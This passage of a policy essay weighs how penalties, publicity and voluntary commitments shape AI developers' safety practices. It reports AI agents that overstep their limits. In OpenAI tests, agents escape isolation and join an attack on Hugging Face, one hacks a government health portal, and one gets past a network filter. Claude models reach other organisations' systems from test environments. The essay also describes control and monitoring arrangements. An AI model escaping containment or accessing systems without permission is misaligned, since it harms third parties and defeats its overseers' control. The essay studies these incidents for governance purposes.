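The AI Office has few people to carry them out. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and thinks its first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years.

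Political pressure gives developers another reason to doubt that heavy penalties will follow. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A developer could conclude that the Commission will hesitate before fining another American company, or that it won't, since it did announce a large fine on Google. In the United States, Trump has signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's use of general nuisance and business law may be harder to block, because those laws were not written for AI.

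The top step, removing a model from the market, would disrupt every business that had built products on that model, and these businesses would object. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the same weakness in a regulator whose only power is closure. Developers have more reason to expect an order to fix one safeguard before the next release, because it would hurt fewer bystanders.

Escalation also depends on how a regulator treats a company that tells the truth. OpenAI told Bonta's office about its 80 losses of control, and the figure became one of the most damaging in the complaint. Rivals may admit less if they believe OpenAI's claim that it cooperated, or answer more fully if they accept the state's account that it withheld the details. A regulator that wants fuller answers has to show that it treats candid companies more mildly.

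### When the first violation is the disaster

Escalation offers the least protection when a first violation can cause irreversible harm. If a paper mill commits one more violation before the regulator reacts, it pollutes some more water. But suppose that six AI developers each commit one serious violation before a regulator moves them to closer supervision, and each violation has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 6 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶), even if none of the six breaks the rules again.

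Advocates of escalation can reply that a regulator need not start with persuasion for every risk. It could require outside approval before a developer runs its most dangerous tests, and keep persuasion for late paperwork. It could also escalate after minor failures instead of waiting for a major one. OpenAI's record gives this some support, because the complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to Myrow, the complaint also describes an OpenAI agent hacking into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. A regulator that had known about these events could have intervened before July.

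The intervention would have had to cover testing. Restricting a model's availability in Europe does little to prevent an accident inside a laboratory, and CBS News reports that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in the attack. An order to stop the tests or isolate them properly would have addressed the danger directly. California is asking for something closer to that, but it sued about four months after the attack.

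Quick escalation also requires someone to notice the warning signs. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only days later, after Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53's reporting deadlines do not solve this, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

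## Whether approval and publicity change what firms do

Regulators act slowly, but other people can respond to a developer's conduct as soon as they hear about it. Their approval or disapproval can matter in itself, because executives and researchers care what others think of them. It can also give others information to act on. A customer who reads that a developer neglects security may buy from a rival, a researcher may turn down a job there, an investor may sell shares, and a regulator may start asking questions.

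Either effect could make up for a weak penalty. In the three-developer game, a developer still gains 6 points by skimping, even after paying the fine of 4. The fine would be enough to deter skimping if the developer also lost more than 6 points in business, or if its managers would give up more than 6 points to avoid the embarrassment.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. In the dilemma, every developer gains when its rivals invest in safety, so a careless developer has as much reason to praise safety as a careful one, and rivals can't tell from the praise which kind of developer it is.

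Customers learn more from a signal that a careless developer would find too expensive to fake. Suppose customers trust any developer that passes a demanding outside audit, and this trust brings in new contracts worth 8 points. A careful developer has already done most of the work and can pass for 2 points, while a careless one would have to spend 12. Only the careful developer will take the audit, so customers can rely on the result. If the contracts were worth 15 points, the careless developer would take the audit too. That would be good if it spent the 12 points on better safeguards, but bad if it spent them on misleading the auditor.

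OpenAI's agreement with its four outside evaluators is harder to fake than a statement of concern, because the evaluators might find problems that the company would prefer to keep quiet. How much outsiders can learn from the agreement depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### Disapproval in the laboratory

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, tested whether disapproval works when it costs nobody money. Students at Purdue University and in Lyon played a public goods game in groups of four, each with 20 units per round to keep or contribute. From the eleventh round, they could see what each other member had contributed and give each one up to ten points. In some groups, each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round and also cost the giver money. In other groups,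 points only expressed disapproval and did not affect earnings.

Average contributions rose from 6.0 to 11.1 units where points took away money, and from 6.6 to 9.0 where they did not. Both kinds of points raised contributions about equally for the first five rounds, but by the last round contributions were clearly higher with the monetary kind. Players still earned similar amounts overall, because monetary punishment used up some of the gains from extra cooperation. Contributions fell in every group when the experimenters withdrew the points.

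Free criticism worked better in groups whose members stayed the same. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, players who could express disapproval contributed only 5.0 units on average. AI developers are more like the fixed groups, since the same few companies face one another for years.

Changing a player's behaviour also seemed to take more than one critic. Players who received free disapproval tended to raise their next contribution only if they received more than 15 of the 30 possible points, and no single critic could give more than ten. Where points took away money, players tended to contribute more after receiving just one point. One company's criticism of a careless rival may therefore achieve little until others join in. Customers may also discount the criticism, because a developer has a commercial reason to call its rivals unsafe.

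In *An Experimental Investigation of Social Norms* (Rege and Telle, 2001), disapproval worked even among strangers who played only once. Students at the University of Oslo each received 150 kroner (about $17) in cash and divided it between a private envelope and one for their group of ten. The experimenters doubled the money in the group envelopes and split it equally among the members. In one version, an experimenter opened the group envelopes in random order, so nobody knew who had given what. In another, students opened their own envelopes in front of the others and wrote the amounts on a blackboard.

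Average contributions were 34 per cent of the maximum in the anonymous version and 68 per cent in the public one. The rules forbade talking and there were no later rounds, so the students probably gave more because they cared what the people watching would think. However, Rege and Telle cite an earlier experiment in which revealing contributions had no significant effect on strangers, and they suspect that its abstract setting made everyday norms seem irrelevant.

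The strangers at Purdue who responded weakly to free disapproval sat at computers and never learned who had contributed what, whereas the students in Oslo stood in front of one another. The chief executives of American nuclear companies were in a similar position to the Oslo students, because they heard one another's grades at private meetings. Much of an AI developer's safety effort comes from decisions by staff whom the public could not name, and who therefore have less to fear from public disapproval.

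In a follow-up, *Indirect social sanctions from monetarily unaffected strangers in a public good game*, Rege and Telle found that observers with no money at stake could raise contributions if players had reason to think the observers were strong contributors themselves. A developer may therefore take criticism more seriously from a company that has taken costly precautions than from one that has not.

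### Pledges, grades and contributions

Developers could also announce what they intend to do and then grade one another on it. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries similarly set their own targets and others review them. Barrett (2015) says that in theory such a review is "cheap talk" and should not affect behaviour, but he notes that earlier experiments had found that people care what others think of them.

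Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested the procedure on 195 students in groups of five. Each student held five cheap chips, worth 10 cents each, and 15 expensive ones, worth €1 each. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe was certain to cost each member €20. Above 50, the probability of catastrophe fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The group had only 25 cheap chips, so it could not reduce the risk by contributing those alone.

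Each group first chose a target, then each student made a non-binding pledge, and then the students contributed in two stages. In some groups, students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grading took place after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end, depending on the group.

Expecting to be graded raised students' promises more reliably than their contributions. Targets and pledges were higher with a review, although the evidence for pledges was weaker. Only the review at the end came close to having a statistically significant effect on contributions. With that review, contributions were 19 per cent higher, at about 69 chips compared with 58, and the average probability of catastrophe was 62 per cent compared with 84.

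The table groups the results by each group's total contribution. A free-rider here is a student who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage.

| Chips contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Average number of free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

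Groups in the bottom row pledged 74.5 chips on average, which would have given them about an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, but they contributed so little that catastrophe became certain. Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, but a high pledge was a much weaker guide to what a student would give. One or two free-riders were often enough to make a group fail, because others cut their own contributions after seeing what was given in the first stage.

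Pledges did not mislead the students for long. In the review between the two stages, grades depended on what a student had already contributed, not on the pledge. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades. Students also graded themselves more leniently than others did. In the final review they gave themselves an average of 2.4, while the others gave them 3.6, where a lower grade is better. This is a reason to distrust a developer's assessment of its own safety work.

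The experiment's results depended on everyone seeing exactly how many chips each person had contributed. A developer's rivals can read its published safety framework but cannot count the hours it spends on testing. The experiment suggests that reviewers will grade developers on their promises if that is all they can see.

### Peer punishment alongside a light legal penalty

Rivals might stop expressing disapproval once the state takes over punishment. Kube and Traxler (2010) tested this in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* with 96 students in Bonn, who played in groups of four with 20 tokens each. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Players could then punish one another, giving up 1 token for every 3 they took from someone else.

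One set of rules also included a legal penalty. Each player had a one in eight chance of being checked, and a checked player who had contributed fewer than 20 tokens paid 1.2 tokens for each one missing. The expected fine was therefore 0.15 tokens per token withheld. Because a contributed token returned only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, a player whom the others did not punish still did better by keeping everything.

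Simply counting punishments would have been misleading, because players who contribute more give others less to punish. The researchers therefore showed each player eleven sets of contributions, ten invented and one real, and asked how they would punish each. Only the decision about the real set counted, and players did not know which set was real.

| | No legal penalty | Light legal penalty |
|---|---|---|
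| Punishment points per person, invented contributions | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Punishment points per person, real contributions | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Average contribution | 11.8 | 15.1 |
| Average earnings | 18.6 | 24.7 |

For the same conduct, players punished one another 18 per cent less when a legal penalty existed. In the simplest comparison, chance could explain this difference. The evidence is stronger after adjusting for how far each target's contribution fell short of the punisher's, and when the same students played under both sets of rules. Punishment of real contributions fell by 57 per cent, partly because there was less free-riding to punish. Contributions rose by 28 per cent, a difference that chance alone would produce in only about one in a hundred experiments. The earnings figures exclude the cost of running a legal system.

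Kube and Traxler offer an explanation based on what a player lost by keeping one more token. The other three players each responded with about 0.06 more punishment points, and every point took away 3 tokens, so the player expected to lose 3 × 3 × 0.06 = 0.54 tokens. Adding the 0.4 tokens that contributing would have returned brought the loss to 0.94, slightly less than the 1 token gained, so free-riding was just worthwhile. The light legal penalty added 0.15, which raised the loss to 1.09. The penalty lowered the general level of peer punishment but not the amount by which punishment rose with each token withheld, so the two together deterred free-riding when neither could alone.

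The margin is narrow, and the experiment was not designed to show why contributions rose. Players may also have expected more of one another under the rule. Still, a light penalty does not have to deter firms by itself if rivals, staff and customers apply most of the pressure.

Removing the legal penalty did not bring peer punishment back. Students who played first with the penalty and then without it punished one another even less after it was removed (0.53 points instead of 0.69), and their average contribution fell from 15.1 to 13.1. A government that passed a safety law and later repealed it could not count on firms to punish one another in its place.

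AI developers also have different motives for punishing than the students in Bonn did. The students gained nothing from hurting each other, so they mainly punished free-riders. A developer that damages a rival's reputation may win that rival's customers, so it may attack its strongest rival instead of the most careless one.

### Publicity as a form of regulation

The best evidence on companies comes from American workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, adopted a common policy for issuing press releases about workplaces that broke its safety rules. It generally sent one to local newspapers and trade publications if the fine exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not publicise these cutoffs. Workplaces with fines just above a cutoff were otherwise like those with fines just below it, so an economist could compare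 what happened around each group.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that an OSHA press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. Violations fell by 73 per cent at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, with smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. OSHA would have needed another 210 inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. A 2017 draft of the paper put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method of calculation. Either number is large, because OSHA and its state counterparts together inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year.

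After the press releases, nearby workplaces improved safety only in areas with strong unions, even if those workplaces had no union of their own. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, who can use news of danger to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The draft favors this explanation over managers' dislike of bad publicity or fear of an inspection. If press releases had worked only by making managers fear inspectors, they should have worked in other areas too.

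Customers can also respond to bad publicity. The Sanford School reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations. It also cites a former OSHA director, who said lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

Researchers at AI developers may have similar power without a union, because they are scarce and can leave for a rival. That would help only if they learned of a problem and cared enough to act. The American Economic Association warns that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect of OSHA's press releases, though it suggests social media could help. AI companies already attract constant coverage, so one more critical story might change less than a first story about a local factory would.

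OSHA's press releases also described violations that an inspector had found and gave the fines for them, while critics of AI developers often lack findings like these. California could publicise violations of SB 53 in the same way once it had found some. Publishing the law's confidential incident reports would give staff and customers more to react to, but developers might then report less.

### Whether violators lose their reputation

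Studies of share prices are less encouraging. When news of a violation breaks, the company's share price falls to reflect everything investors expect it to lose. If the company's value falls by $50 million and its fines, damages and clean-up costs come to $20 million, the other $30 million is an estimate of the harm to its reputation, meaning business that investors expect it to lose or to win only on worse terms.

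*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to companies that had broken American environmental law. The companies lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as their legal penalties, so little of it could be attributed to reputational damage. A summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, which has the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148.

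Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this finding for the original period and then examined more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and there was again no significant loss of reputation on average.

These results fit the evidence from OSHA if reputation matters mainly to people who deal with the company and could suffer from its conduct. Workers in a dangerous factory can demand higher pay or leave. People who live downstream of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Its customers may dislike the pollution but still want its products.

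The effect of publicity on an AI developer could depend on whom its failure harms. A business whose chatbot leaks its customers' data will look for another supplier. But when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's customers could keep using its products as before. Catastrophic risks also fall mostly on outsiders, so publicity may do least to encourage the precautions that matter most to the public. Those precautions would then depend more on legal penalties, as they did for pollution.

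The share-price method has limits too. It measures what investors expect, but managers might spend money to avoid public embarrassment even when it wouldn't hurt profits. It also measures the violator's loss, while Johnson measured how other workplaces behaved. A press release could scare nearby employers into fixing hazards even if investors ignored it.

### Grades for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the main developers. In July 2025 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. That December Anthropic's grade stayed the same, while OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. No company scored above a D in either edition for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that humans could no longer control.

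Two companies' grades rose slightly, but this does not show that the July grades made them more careful. California passed SB 53 between the two editions, and companies were preparing for new European rules. The experts also rely heavily on published documents and companies' answers to questions, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more about what it already does. Disclosure has some value because it gives others something to check, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a release.

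No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a grade on an AI developer's safety practices. If a company announced that it had changed a policy after a bad grade, that would be better evidence of an effect than a change in the grade, though the company might have been planning the policy change anyway.

Evidence that customers reward safety is also thin. Most respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so. It would be stronger evidence if customers paid extra for a safer model or gave up a better one. Anthropic has very large revenue and the joint highest grade in the December index, but its customers may choose its models for their coding ability rather than their safety.

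A study like Johnson's would be hard to repeat for AI. He could compare many workplaces on either side of a cutoff, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and all of them see the same news. Researchers could more easily test whether buyers value safety grades. They could offer businesses a choice of models at different prices, show the grades to a random half, and see whether those businesses paid more for models with higher grades. If they did, developers would at least have a commercial reason to seek higher grades.

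## How AI developers have kept commitments that carry no penalty

Since 2023, AI developers have made safety promises to governments and to one another, most of which carry no penalty if broken. Their later conduct is the most direct evidence of whether public endorsement is enough. A kept promise is stronger evidence if the developer gave up something substantial to keep it and outsiders could verify it.

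### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard unreleased model weights against theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images so people can recognise them. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

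Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company restricts access to model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

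OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). None of the other ten companies scored above 53 per cent, and Apple scored 13. The table shows, in per cent, the average for each commitment across all 16 companies and the scores of four leading developers.

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
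|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
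| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Securing model weights | 23 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

The paper's abstract gives the average score for weight security as 17 per cent instead of 23. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

Companies did best on the commitments that required the least of them. Half of them made no audio or image models and so met the marking commitment without doing anything, although the eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Every company described what its models could do, which also advertises them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share unpublished information with the government. Security for model weights, a shared safety measure, had the lowest score.

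Free-riding would produce that pattern, but the weight security score is poor evidence that companies were free-riding. A company that explains in detail how it guards its weights may help thieves, so some may have kept the promise without publishing the details. Several signatories hardly develop models at all, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main model.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The scores can also overstate compliance. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation.

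The scores also do not show that the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Peer influence could explain that gap, but so could the fact that the members include the developers with the most advanced models, who have more to test and report.

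The companies were also reluctant to renew their promises when the government changed. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 whether they would keep their promises to President Biden, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment breaks no promise, but it gives rivals very little basis for predicting whether a company will keep its commitments, which matters if those rivals cooperate only when others do.

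### Safety policies after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company's main commitment was to write a framework for managing severe risks.

A February 2025 list by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes eight companies with published policies of this kind: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight had signed in Seoul, so at least half of the signatories had published a policy within nine months. No study like that of Wang and colleagues appears to have scored whether the companies follow their policies.

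Writing such a policy takes little besides staff time. Following it becomes expensive when a model is dangerous enough that the policy requires the company to stop.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable and more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

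Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief executive similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a company that doesn't build AI may leave the technology to authoritarian powers (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic changed its pledge from that of an unconditional contributor to that of a conditional cooperator. In the earlier example of ten developers, losing the one unconditional contributor did the most damage. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any rival took Anthropic's change as a reason to relax.

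Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. The obvious objection is that the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is closest and the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. A deterrence theorist would say the episode shows how weak an unenforced promise is, since the company could rewrite it before it became hard to keep.

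In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, and the new version relies on published risk reports that outsiders can criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct but accepted more scrutiny of its claims, which is a real concession but demands much less of the company than a pause would.

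### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, it and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation that August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems from a test environment, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

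OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

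In September OpenAI went further. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by the 25th had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

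These steps probably cost far more than any fine now in American AI law. At the earlier estimate of $9 million per week of delay, a two-week delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size $18 million. Shelving a model could cost even more, because rivals can use the time to win the company's customers.

The pauses therefore count against the claim that developers accept only precautions that require little sacrifice unless someone forces them to do more. They are weaker evidence that developers keep their promises, because both companies were reacting to events rather than carrying out a pledge to each other. The precautions also came after the accidents they might have prevented, and the public knows about the pauses mainly from the companies themselves.

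### Fear of lawsuits

A company that has just had a serious accident has another reason to stop. If OpenAI had carried on as before and its agents had attacked a second company, the victim's lawyers could have argued that OpenAI knew the danger and ignored it. The threat of such a lawsuit can work even if no safety law sets a penalty.

California's later subpoena and lawsuit show that the threat was real. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and foreign governments as investigating AI companies more and more aggressively. California's subpoena cannot have caused the August pauses, which came before it, but a company's lawyers would not have needed a subpoena to foresee legal trouble.

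Anthropic's openness fits this explanation less well. The company published its four cases, which gave possible plaintiffs evidence they might never have found. It may have expected the facts to come out anyway, since the victims knew someone had broken into their systems, or it may have hoped courts would be more lenient with a candid company.

Commercial self-interest could also explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that enters systems without permission, so the developer may have held the model back as ordinary quality control.

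Fear of antitrust suits can also discourage cooperation. Plaintiffs have already filed suits alleging that AI developers coordinated to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring. Pausing alone is legally safer for a developer than agreeing with its rivals to pause.

A costly pause by a developer that had suffered no incident would help show whether developers pause out of conscience or fear. The 2026 record contains no clear case. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but Meta too had disclosed a testing incident. If the developers stopped mainly because they feared the courts, their pauses support the case for escalation more than the view that public commitments are enough.

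### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

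He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk also backed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

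None of them had to give up anything to endorse a general slowdown. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The release is consistent with Amodei's statement that progress would still seem fast, but it shows that his call did not require Anthropic to change how it usually operates. The promise about evaluators was more specific, so outsiders could compare it with what the companies did.

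Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

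OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements to the one between Anthropic and METR.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
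| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

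Critics concluded that OpenAI had not done what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

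Dismissed employees may hold a grudge, but Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees with their main point. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although Amodei had given this as the main purpose of having evaluators.

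The agreements still have some value. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that Apollo has a similar right to explain publicly the limits of its work. If OpenAI and Transluce follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, as they intend, Altman will seem to have kept his promise late rather than broken it.

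The sequence resembles conditional cooperation, since OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's and both companies then did something that no law required. It also resembles the result of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, in which students who expected a review raised their promises more reliably than their contributions. Altman matched Amodei's promise almost immediately, but two months later OpenAI delivered less than Anthropic had.

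Factors other than peer pressure also influenced OpenAI. It announced the agreements in the week that California sued, but the suit cannot have prompted them, because Reuters reported on the negotiations in October and Transluce's announcement is dated three days before the suit. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the accord it had signed at the White House in September, according to ITPro.

Amodei thinks competition for staff spreads good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he reports that those companies then almost always take an interest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this account and notes that applicants may name such a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The account fits Johnson's evidence that employers improve safety when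 they fear their workers' response, but it comes from Anthropic's head and makes the company look good.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei sets out principles for AI legislation and then describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September calls for four layers of control at companies that develop the most capable models. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A committee of the board should oversee both checks and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

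President Trump described the voluntary accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Their signatures, like Anthropic's support for SB 53, are therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a new burden. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

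On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

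The dates make these commitments better than those of 2023. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies make precise promises and publish evidence that they have kept them. It will be clear whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the company can still negotiate how much the auditor may see, and the promise is easy to keep if a six-week pilot counts as an external audit. The companies agreed only to "aim" for the date set for the board review.

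All six signatories except xAI also signed the 2023 commitments. Those five averaged 71 per cent and scored lowest on securing model weights. If they treat the accord the same way, they will hire auditors and publish descriptions of their controls on time, but will be slower with anything that is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. The announcement due on 31 December is the only one of the four steps that the companies have expressly agreed to make public.

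## What happens when safety effort cannot be seen

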